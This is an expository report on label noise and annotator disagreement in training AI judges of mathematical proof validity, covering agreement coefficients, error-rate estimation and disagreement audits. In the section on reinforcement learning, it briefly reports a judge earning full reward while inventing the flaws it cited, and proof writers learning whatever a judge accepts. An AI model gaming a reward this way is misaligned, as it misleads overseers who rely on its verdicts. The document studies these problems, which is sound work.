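# Annotator disagreement and label noise in training judges of output validity

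## Validity labels and why labellers disagree

A validity judge is a machine-learning model that decides whether an AI system's output is valid. The output may be a mathematical proof, an answer to a question or a claim drawn from a source document. A written criterion defines "valid", for example by requiring that every step of the proof follows or that the source supports the claim. Human labellers read hundreds or thousands of outputs and give each one a validity label, usually "valid" or "invalid". Developers then train the judge on these labels to predict how people would label outputs that nobody has read. Labellers often disagree, sometimes because one of them is wrong and sometimes because the criterion does not settle the case.

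Developers use such judges where a mechanical check is not enough. A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProofVerifier* that a final claim can be correct even when the proof behind it is invalid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 people with olympiad experience to grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. On competition problems with known answers, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was almost 30% lower when graders also required a valid proof than when only the final answer counted. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 8% lower.

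The simplest use of a judge is scoring. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matched frontier models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. A judge can also pick the best of several attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues raised the share of valid proofs from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, from 26% to 47% by having the same model compare its eight attempts at each problem in pairs. A judge can also supply the reward for training another model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof verifier and used its scores to train a proof writer. Mistakes do the most harm in this last use, because the proof writer learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

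### How a judge learns from labels

In supervised learning, the model reads an output and assigns a probability q to the verdict "valid". Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is −log q when the label is "valid" and −log(1 − q) when it is "invalid", so the loss is large when the model confidently contradicts the label. When several people have labelled the same output, developers usually keep only the majority verdict, a practice that Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*.

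In reinforcement learning, the judge writes an analysis of the output, ends with a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches the label. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model this way on 1,733 labelled proofs, and its accuracy on 292 unseen ones rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. Shao and colleagues used three grades, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the judge's grade and s the expert's, so a near miss still received partial reward. They noticed that a judge could receive the full reward for a correct low grade while inventing the flaws it cited, so they trained a second model to check whether those flaws existed. Yang and colleagues tried supervised training on analyses written by other language models but gave it up because the judge's reasoning got worse, probably from copying quirks of style. Their result applies to imitating whole analyses and is not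 evidence against supervised training on human verdicts alone.

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both treat the label as correct. If someone has marked a broken proof "valid", supervised training pushes the judge towards accepting it, and reinforcement learning rewards the judge for missing the flaw.

### Noise and variation

The true label of an output is the verdict that the criterion requires, if it requires a single verdict. Developers usually cannot observe the true label, so they train or score the judge against a reference label, which is a recorded verdict that may come from one person, a vote or a discussion. Label noise consists of reference labels that differ from the true label. Label variation is disagreement among careful labellers because the criterion allows more than one verdict.

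Two labellers may disagree about a solution because one of them overlooked a sign error. The true label is then "invalid", a closer reading will establish it, and the developer should correct the record. They may also disagree about how much detail a written solution needs. If the criterion has no rule on that, neither a closer reading nor a third labeller will settle it. Recording only one side's verdict then trains the judge to be certain about a question on which competent readers disagree. Treating the sign error as a matter of opinion is just as harmful, because the judge learns to give an invalid proof an even chance of being valid.

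The running example is a developer who wants a judge of written solutions to competition mathematics problems. She collects 1,000 solutions from language models, and two people label each one independently. She uses the rule from Dekoninck and colleagues, which counts a solution as valid if it would earn at least five of the seven points in full grading. Under this rule, a solution can still be valid if it contains a small computational slip with an easy fix, but not if it calls a step trivial when the step is not immediately obvious. Yang and colleagues needed about 90 hours to get two labels on each of 864 proofs, with a third person settling disagreements, so the developer should expect to pay for roughly 100 hours.

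The two labellers agree that 580 solutions are valid and 324 are invalid, and they disagree on the remaining 96. Their agreement rate, the share of outputs on which two labellers give the same verdict, is 90.4%. Dekoninck and colleagues found the same rate among the proofs that two people graded, which were about a tenth of their total.

### Sources of disagreement

Many of the 96 splits will involve a flaw that one labeller saw and the other missed. Dekoninck and colleagues show a typical case in a proof by the model DeepSeek-R1. The proof used the fact that a certain sum is at least 3, subtracted a third of that sum from 3, and concluded that the result is at least 2, when it is actually at most 2. The surrounding algebra looks orderly, so a reader in a hurry will miss the error. When their coordinator reviewed the disagreements between graders, most came from overlooked errors, which rewording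 the instructions could not have prevented.

Experts also overlook errors. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes minor and major mistakes as common in the published literature. It explains that readers have managed anyway because mathematicians with poor intuition tend to leave superficial flaws that arouse suspicion before anyone checks the details. A language model can write fluent prose around a bad argument, so labellers of AI proofs probably get less help from such cues.

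When a criterion is vague, two labellers can disagree even if both have noticed everything on the page. If a solution skips a page of algebra with "after expanding, the inequality follows", one labeller may call this a gap and the other may call it routine. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote a rule that such a solution fails, and refined their instructions in a pilot with about 300 proofs. Other standards stay unstated. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, attributed either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. They evaluated identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. A labeller who does not know whether to read an AI's solution as a student's or a colleague's has to guess which standard applies.

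Experts can disagree about validity even when the material is elementary. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Random mistakes would not vary by field, so part of the disagreement must come from a difference between the two groups, most likely in their standards.

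Missing expertise also makes labellers disagree in a consistent way. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of two people checking the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge marks it true on both occasions, and the other marks it false on both. The equivalent in the running example is a solution that relies on a theorem one labeller has never met. Dekoninck and colleagues guarded against this by letting graders abstain and by giving undergraduate-level problems only to graders with the necessary background. Differences in rank can hide a gap in expertise. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) observes that a student will often not press a disagreement about a proof with a senior mathematician, which is a good reason to collect the two verdicts separately, before any discussion.

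Fatigue and carelessness make labellers contradict their own earlier labels. In another example from Chew and colleagues, the same person marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true one time and false the next. Someone reading her fortieth solution of the day may accept a proof she would have rejected that morning. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend short tasks and small batches for this reason.

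Labellers also disagree about borderline cases. For example, when an almost complete solution skips a short argument, graders could defend either four points or five. If the developer's threshold lies between those scores, two careful graders can reach opposite verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues let graders flag a judgement as uncertain, and fewer than 3% of the proofs carry that flag. This figure may understate the number of borderline cases, because a grader can feel sure of a verdict that an equally careful colleague would reverse.

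### Random and shared errors

Two rates describe how a labeller errs. The miss rate m is the probability that she marks an invalid output valid; the false-alarm rate f is the probability that she marks a valid output invalid. A labeller of proofs will often have the higher m, since a miss takes only a lapse of attention, while a false alarm means objecting to a step that was sound. Together with the share of invalid outputs, π, these rates determine the label error rate e, the probability that her verdict differs from the true label:

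e = πm + (1 − π)f

Suppose that the criterion determines whether each of the 1,000 solutions in the running example is valid, and that 400 are invalid, though the developer cannot see this. Each labeller has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and so passes 40 invalid solutions and rejects 12 valid ones, so e is 5.2%. If their errors are random, meaning that one labeller's error on a solution doesn't make the other's more likely, they will disagree on about 96 solutions, as they did in the example. They will both pass the same invalid solution only about four times.

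Suppose instead that 20 of the invalid solutions contain a flaw so well hidden that every labeller misses it, and that each labeller misses another 20 at random. The miss rate is still 10%, but the number of disagreements falls to about 61, and the number of invalid solutions that both labellers pass rises from four to about 21. The labels look more reliable but contain just as many errors. Systematic errors, the ones that many labellers share, are harder to deal with than random ones because a second labeller exposes most random errors but not the shared ones. A judge can also learn the shared errors as though they were part of the criterion.

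For eleven years, mathematicians widely accepted Kempe's incorrect proof of the four colour conjecture, which holds that four colours suffice for any map. *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* attributes their acceptance to light scrutiny.

### Disagreement as error and as information

Researchers have dealt with all this in two ways. The older tradition assumes one true label per output and treats disagreement as error around it. Chew and colleagues state the assumption in the form that survey researchers and psychologists use for measurement:

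Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here Y is the observed label and μ is the true one. The error has three parts: β for the difficulty of the item, ρ for the labeller's lasting tendencies, and σ for passing conditions such as tiredness. For yes/no verdicts, the sum represents a tendency to label correctly, which another function converts into a probability. They fitted a version of the model to a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, taking the consensus as the truth. The tendency to make errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), then between annotators (0.30) and between rounds of labelling (0.22). Four people are too few to estimate the variation between annotators precisely, but the result suggests that errors cluster on particular items.

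If each item has one correct label, the developer has to recover it. She can take a majority vote, have the labellers discuss their disagreements, or bring in a third person, as Yang and colleagues did. She can also set aside the hardest items.

The newer tradition accepts that careful people may read the same item differently and treats the difference as worth keeping. Chew and colleagues model each labeller i as having her own truth, μ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is her stable departure from the shared reading μ. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, trace how language researchers moved from discarding such differences to using them to improve models. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people rated or compared AI responses. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that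 where annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their labels is the correct training target. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), some authors who write of "disagreement" find it informative and others regard it as noise, so the term alone does not show which view an author holds.

Insisting on a single answer can lead labellers to agree on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. But a developer who keeps every label as a legitimate point of view also keeps errors caused by misread signs or fatigue. Kraus and Kroll raise this objection themselves, although they favour preserving disagreement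 in subjective tasks.

The choice should depend on the criterion, and Kraus and Kroll borrow a useful scale for making it. One end covers properties anyone can observe, such as whether a quotation appears word for word in the source. A disagreement there means somebody made a mistake. The middle covers patterns that guidelines can define fairly well but that still leave some ambiguous cases, such as whether a source supports a paraphrase. The far end covers judgments for which labellers have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, such as whether an explanation is convincing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls a task indeterminate when an item can have several "correct" ratings, and most tasks at this end fit that definition.

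When the question is validity, proofs are closer to the first end than most things people label. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs, those using standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might not share their view. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found widespread disagreement about other qualities of a single proof, namely its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility.

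Even the best-qualified readers can remain divided over validity. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) examines the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. The number theorist Peter Scholze says he found a gap in the proof, and the dispute continued after a journal peer-reviewed and published Mochizuki's papers. Formal derivation, which a computer can check, didn't settle the dispute either, because turning an informal proof into a formal one requires an exceptionally detailed understanding of every step.

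Competition solutions rarely raise difficulties that serious. The developer with 1,000 of them can sensibly start by assuming that each has one correct label, and that most of her labellers' 96 disagreements are probably slips that a third careful reading would settle. She should expect some disagreements to remain, mainly where both labellers found the same omission but differed on how much it mattered. For those, she needs either a more precise rule about omissions or a record that keeps both verdicts.

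## Measuring agreement and estimating the label error rate

To estimate how often her labellers are wrong, the developer first measures how often they disagree. She draws a random sample of the kind of outputs the judge will have to handle, and two people label each one without seeing the other's verdict. A sample picked for convenience, such as one without the longest solutions, would usually overstate agreement. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, drew 200 of the benchmark's 1,534 tasks at random and checked that their mix of difficulty levels and databases did not differ significantly from that of the whole set.

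Agreement should be computed from annotators' original labels, because discussion brings labels together. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, had two annotators label 200 agent runs separately and a third person settle their disagreements, and it reports agreement from before that last step. Annotators agreed 89% of the time about duplicated steps, which they could see in one place, and less often about defects in the structure of a whole run.

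If the sample contains n outputs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate A is

A ± 1.96 √(A(1 − A)/n)

For the 1,000 solutions in the running example, A is 90.4% and the interval runs from 88.6% to 92.2%. With only 200 solutions, it would run from 86.3% to 94.5%. This formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but solutions to the same problem are not, because a confusing problem can make labellers disagree on several of its solutions. If the 1,000 solutions are eight attempts at each of 125 problems, and disagreements on the same problem have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 and the margin widens from 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Correcting for this clustering can change a conclusion. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a finding about planted defects in AI code review disappeared after such a correction;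 the original test had assumed 24 independent observations.

An overall rate also hides differences between classes. In the running example, when one labeller marks a solution valid, the other agrees 92% of the time, compared with 87% when one marks it invalid.

Annotators disagree more on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the earliest error in each solution written by a language model, or mark it error-free. Three people labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if needed until three agreed. The table gives the share of solutions on which the first three agreed.

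| Problem set | Solutions labelled correct | Solutions labelled erroneous |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH (competition) | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 80.1% | 47.8% |

The task accounts for part of the gap between the columns, because two people who both reject a solution but blame different steps count as disagreeing. This does not explain why agreement falls from the top row to the bottom. Both columns also overstate how often the labellers agreed, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all for lack of agreement.

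### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who mark almost everything valid will agree most of the time even if they read nothing. Statisticians therefore compare A with C, the agreement they would expect by chance, and compute

(A − C)/(1 − C)

This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The common coefficients differ mainly in how they define C.

In Cohen's kappa, the agreement expected by chance, C, depends on how often each labeller marks outputs valid. If the two labellers' rates are p₁ and p₂, then C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

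Krippendorff's alpha is usually written as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. For two labellers and complete data, alpha is not exactly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though James (2026) describes it that way in *Counting on Consensus*. The formulas in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* show that alpha uses the average share p = (p₁ + p₂)/2 for both labellers, so C = p² + (1 − p)², and adds a small upward correction to A that nearly disappears in large samples. Alpha and kappa therefore diverge when one labeller is more lenient than the other.

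The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which sets the chance term C to 2p(1 − p). *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this term can never exceed 0.5.

If each labeller marks the solution valid in half of the running example's 96 disagreements, each marks 62.8% of all the solutions valid. Kappa and alpha are then both 0.79, and AC1 is 0.82. With classes this balanced, the choice of coefficient makes little difference.

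The choice between kappa and AC1 matters a great deal when one class dominates. Suppose both labellers mark 95% of outputs valid and agree on 92%. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.16, while AC1 for the same labels is 0.91.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of high agreement with a low kappa. Three annotators judged whether each of 100 Danish exam questions required culture-specific knowledge, and 277 of their 300 verdicts were "yes". Average pairwise agreement was 0.89 and AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more labellers, was only 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.51. The Swedish annotators also had a pairwise agreement of 0.89, but their verdicts were more evenly divided, and their kappa was 0.77. The same arithmetic applies to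 validity labels.

Correctness labels are especially prone to high agreement with a low kappa because most outputs may be correct. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checking annotations agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was 0 on some sets in which one annotator gave every item the same verdict. This always happens when one annotator's verdicts never vary, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement, however high that is.

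The low kappa can reflect a real problem with the labels, although writers on the subject often call this pattern the kappa paradox and recommend AC1 as the remedy. In the 95% example, each labeller rejects 50 outputs in every 1,000, and they agree on only ten of those rejections. If their errors are independent and equally common on valid and invalid outputs, only about nine of each labeller's 50 rejections are correct. A judge trained on such labels would learn little about what makes an output invalid, even though most of the labels are right. AC1 can also be high when the labels are worthless. Two people who mark 95% of outputs valid at random, without reading them, will have a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90.

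The developer should therefore publish the four counts (both valid, both invalid and each kind of disagreement) so that readers can compute any coefficient. She should also be wary of verbal grades such as "substantial", which many papers use for a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch, who devised the scale, acknowledged that its boundaries were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that the scale does not apply to AC1.

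### From agreement to the label error rate

None of these coefficients is an error rate. To get one, note that when there are only two possible verdicts and one of them is true, two labellers disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and b the share of outputs on which both are wrong. Then

1 − A = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

and their average error rate is (1 − A)/2 + b. In the running example, the 96 disagreements alone put the average at 4.8% or more. The unknown part is b, because an output that both labellers got wrong looks just like one that both got right.

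The usual way forward is to assume b. If both labellers have the same error rate e and err independently, then b = e², and they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − e)² + e²

Rearranging gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)², and so

e = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2

With A = 90.4%, this gives an error rate of 5.1%, and the confidence interval for A gives a range of 4.1% to 6.1%. If the developer moved to harder problems and agreement fell to 82%, the square root would be 0.8 and e would be 10%.

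The formula depends on four assumptions:

- Every output has one true label. If the criterion leaves some cases open, the formula counts legitimate differences as errors.
- The labellers have equal error rates. This one is fairly harmless: if the real rates are 2% and 8%, the formula gives 5.1%, close to the average. It cannot show which labeller is worse.
- Each labeller is right more often than wrong. Error rates of 10% and 90% produce the same agreement, so the developer has to rule out the larger one herself.
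- One labeller's error on an output makes the other's no more likely.

Two labellers can err independently among the invalid outputs, and independently among the valid ones, and still have correlated errors overall. If both miss flaws more often than they raise false alarms, an output that one of them got wrong is more likely to be invalid, so the other is more likely to have got it wrong too. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) and *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) both criticise an earlier method, by Platanios and colleagues, for overlooking this.

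In the running example, the formula only slightly underestimates the error rate, giving 5.1% when the true rate is 5.2%. But if only 10% of solutions were invalid, and labellers wrongly accepted 40% of those and wrongly rejected 1% of the valid ones, the formula would give 3.4% when the true rate was 4.9%.

### Why separate rates need a third labeller

A developer who plans to use her judge as a reward will care more about misses than false alarms, but she cannot estimate the rate of either from two labellers' verdicts. The verdicts fall into four combinations whose shares add up to 100%, so she has three independent numbers. She has five unknowns: a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each labeller, and the share of outputs that are invalid. Assuming that the labellers have identical rates leaves three unknowns, but the two kinds of disagreement then have the same expected frequency, so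 only two independent numbers remain.

Each row of the following table fits the running example's 580 agreed valid, 324 agreed invalid and 96 disputed solutions, to within rounding. The last two columns give the expected splits if a third labeller with the same rates read all 1,000 solutions.

| Invalid solutions | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Two say valid, one invalid | One says valid, two invalid |
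|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 2% | 45 | 98 |
| 320 | 0% | 7.6% | 133 | 11 |
| 427 | 12.9% | 0% | 19 | 125 |

A third labeller makes it possible to tell whether misses or false alarms explain the disagreement, because misses tend to produce two rejections and one acceptance, while false alarms tend to produce two acceptances and one rejection.

Three labellers produce eight combinations of verdicts and therefore seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: three miss rates, three false-alarm rates and the share π of invalid outputs. If errors are independent within each class, which statisticians call conditional independence, each frequency follows from the unknowns. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) writes out all eight equations. The one for three "valid" verdicts is

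P(all three say valid) = πm₁m₂m₃ + (1 − π)(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)

The unknowns can be solved for in steps. Score a rejection as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and write d₁ for 1 − m₁ − f₁, which measures how well labeller 1 tells the classes apart. The covariance of two labellers' verdicts, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is

c₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂

The corresponding three-way quantity, the average product of all three labellers' deviations from their own means, is

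t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃

Dividing t by √(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) cancels the d terms and leaves (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)), which depends only on π. In the running example this ratio is 0.408, so π is 40%. With π known, d₁ follows from c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = π(1 − π)d₁². Labeller 1 rejects a share f₁ + πd₁ of all outputs, so the observed rejection rate gives f₁ and then m₁. The same steps work for the other two labellers.

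The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which every labeller is usually wrong, and the developer excludes it by assuming her labellers do better than chance. The method fails if a labeller cannot tell the classes apart or if one class is absent, and it becomes imprecise when either is nearly true. The Dawid–Skene algorithm fits the same kind of model when many people each label only some of the outputs.

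With three labellers, solving the seven equations uses all seven frequencies, so none are left to test the independence assumption. A fourth labeller makes a test possible. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes solving the equations for each of the four possible trios and comparing the answers. In its experiments, the answers were consistent when the errors had little correlation and inconsistent when the correlation was large.

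Medical statisticians have found related checks unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They ran 504 combinations of settings 1,000 times each and fitted a model that wrongly assumed the tests' errors were independent. Standard checks of overall fit detected a problem in 65–74% of cases. Checks on individual pairs flagged the correlated pair only 10–12% of the time, and flagged the two uncorrelated tests 50–65% of the time. The fitted model typically understated the miss rates of the correlated tests by about nine percentage points. Adding terms for shared errors is not an easy fix. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that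 the extra unknowns can leave the model without a unique solution.

### Shared blind spots

If every labeller missed the same 20 hidden flaws, as in the earlier variant of the running example, the formula would give an error rate of 3.1%, but the true rate would still be 5.2%.

The gap can be far larger. Suppose each labeller errs on 5% of one group of outputs, which makes up 90% of the total, and on 95% of the rest, perhaps because those solutions rest on a theorem that everyone misremembers in the same way. Suppose also that the labellers' errors are independent within each group. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the first group and on the same share of the second, where they are usually both wrong. Overall agreement is therefore 90.5%, and the formula gives an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%. Based on the 5% estimate, the developer would expect both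 labellers to be wrong on two or three of every 1,000 outputs, when they would both be wrong on about 93.

Adding more labellers of the same kind would not reveal this problem. If each labeller is wrong 95% of the time on the treacherous outputs, the developer sees the same pattern of votes as if those outputs had the opposite true labels and each labeller were wrong 5% of the time. This is true with three labellers or thirty, so comparing estimates from different trios would show perfect consistency. A majority vote of three would be wrong on more than 99% of the treacherous outputs.

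Real labellers do make identical mistakes. During work on *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), a test for students, two coders entered the same wrong code for an answer in one booklet, and the team found the error only when it rechecked all the scoring. Zheng and colleagues found a few solutions, under 1%, that their experts had accepted as free of errors although the final answer did not match the reference answer. Most came from the olympiad-level problems. Some of those reference answers may have been wrong, but where they were right, at least three experts had missed the same flaw. James also warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

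A second labeller that works differently from the first is less likely to repeat its errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) checked 1,065 machine-made labels with a model from another family, which agreed with 96.5% of them. The paper attributes 11% of its classifier's apparent mistakes to label disagreement and the other 89% to the classifier, because both labellers agreed on the items in that 89%. This split is accurate only if the two labelling models rarely make the same errors, which their agreement cannot establish.

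### Finding the errors that labellers share

To measure b, the developer needs evidence beyond the labellers' own verdicts. She can plant flaws by taking solutions she knows are valid, breaking a step in each, and mixing them in with the others without telling anyone. The share of these that labellers pass directly estimates their miss rate for flaws of that kind, and the share that both labellers pass estimates how often they both miss the same flaw. If a labeller passes 10 of 100 planted flaws, the 95% interval for her miss rate is about 5% to 17%. However, deliberately broken steps may be easier to spot than a language model's own mistakes, and the developer can't plant types of error she hasn't thought of.

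Formal checks don't depend on a reader's attention. If a solution's final answer contradicts a reliable answer key, any label of "valid" on it is wrong. But a correct final answer doesn't show that the solution is valid, especially on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues' experts found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. A proof assistant is a program that goes further, verifying every step of a proof written in a formal language. But whoever translates the solution into that language may repair a gap without saying so, making the formal proof sound even though the original solution fails the criterion.

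Slower expert review finds flaws that neither method covers, and reviews of benchmarks suggest that even a careful first pass can miss many errors. The *SALUS* reviewers judged 68 of their 200 sampled tasks to be erroneous, and 47 of those errors had survived a manual review by the benchmark's own maintainers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that 135 of 350 problems were revised and 12 were removed.

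SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had an even stricter initial review. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that three experts independently reviewed each task before it was included. At least six engineers later re-examined each of 138 tasks that a model kept failing, and OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Those tasks were more likely than most to be faulty, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest, but at least 16% of the full set was flawed. All three cases concern benchmark tasks, which take more work to check than a single verdict, so the percentages don't apply to validity labels.

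The developer can run a smaller review of her own, provided it includes outputs on which her labellers agreed. The usual shortcut of reviewing only the disagreements leaves b unmeasured. Suppose she gives an expert a random 200 of the 904 agreed solutions, with ample time for each, and the expert finds six wrong labels, or 3%. Then b is about 0.904 × 3% = 2.7%, and the average error rate is 4.8% + 2.7% = 7.5%, about one and a half times the formula's 5.1%. Because six errors is a small count, the sampling uncertainty in b alone puts the rate anywhere from about 6% to 11%. Any flaw that the expert also misses would push the rate higher.

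## Telling mistakes from real ambiguity

If two people label 1,000 solutions to harder problems and their agreement falls to 82%, they disagree on 180 solutions. The earlier estimate of a 10% label error rate at that level of agreement counts each disagreement as a mistake by one of the labellers. To find out how many were mistakes, the developer has to ask why the labellers disagreed.

### The disagreement audit

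She can start by reviewing all 180 disagreements, but if there were thousands, she would review a random sample. If she drew 60 of the 180 at random and found 42 mistakes, the share of mistakes among all 180 would probably be between 60% and 80%.

The labeller who rejected the solution writes down which step fails and why. The one who accepted it often has no particular step to cite, so she replies to the objection by explaining why the step holds or conceding that it doesn't. Each reads the other's reason without a name attached and labels the solution again in private. The developer records who changed her verdict and in which direction.

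A change of mind suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one, because annotators sometimes give up a correct verdict. A third reader therefore checks the disputed step and classifies the disagreement as a mistake or real ambiguity.

| Kind of case | What the third reader finds | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked flaw | One labeller missed a false step or objected to a sound one | Corrects the label |
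| Unclear rule | Both labellers noticed the same thing, and the criterion does not say whether it passes | Rewrites the criterion and relabels |
| Open case | Both labellers applied the criterion carefully, and the developer has no good reason to prefer either verdict | Keeps both verdicts |

When a labeller overlooks a flaw, the developer usually only needs to correct the label. If the same labeller keeps overlooking flaws, the developer can also look at her training, her workload or the labelling interface.

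An unclear rule affects more solutions than the disputed ones. If the labellers disagree about "after expanding, the inequality follows", the developer has to decide whether a solution may skip that much algebra and then relabel every solution that skips it, including those on which the labellers agreed. Some of those agreements will be luck, and keeping their old labels would train the judge on two different rules.

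Whether a case is open or the rule is just unclear depends partly on the developer, since she can always force an answer by writing another rule. Doing so makes sense if she has a reason to prefer that answer and would apply it everywhere. If any rule would be arbitrary, she should record both verdicts and can train the judge on both. For applications that need a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest following the model of courts, where the majority's ruling is binding but dissenting opinions stay on record.

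### VariErr: asking labellers to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure of this kind on natural language inference, where an annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 items. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

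At least a month later, the same four people saw all the label-explanation pairs for each item, including their own, with no names attached. They separately judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgements. They didn't have to agree on a final answer. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own pairs. Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 counted as errors because none of the people who had given them still supported them. With those errors removed, items still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average. Krippendorff's alpha, computed with partial credit for overlapping sets of labels, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the team kept only the pairs that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of that rise is automatic, because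 deleting labels that most people reject necessarily increases agreement on the rest.

The 500 items came from examples on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so VariErr can't show how common errors are in ordinary data. It does show that errors and legitimate differences often occur in the same set of labels, and that people reject some of their own labels when they see them again beside other people's reasons.

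Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it, as one VariErr item shows. In the premise, the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and in the second sentence they could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. Two others chose neutral, explaining that the premise gives no upper limit. In the second round, the first annotator rejected her own explanation, so VariErr records her label as an error. Two of her three colleagues accepted the explanation, and a vote among them would have kept the label.

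The opposite problem was common with neutral labels. Annotators or their colleagues rejected 153 neutral pairs, and in 92 of those cases the annotator who wrote the explanation still accepted it. Some may have had a defensible reading, and others may have repeated their mistake. In the running example, a labeller who misremembers a theorem will probably stand by her verdict however often she reviews it, so the third reader is there to catch such cases.

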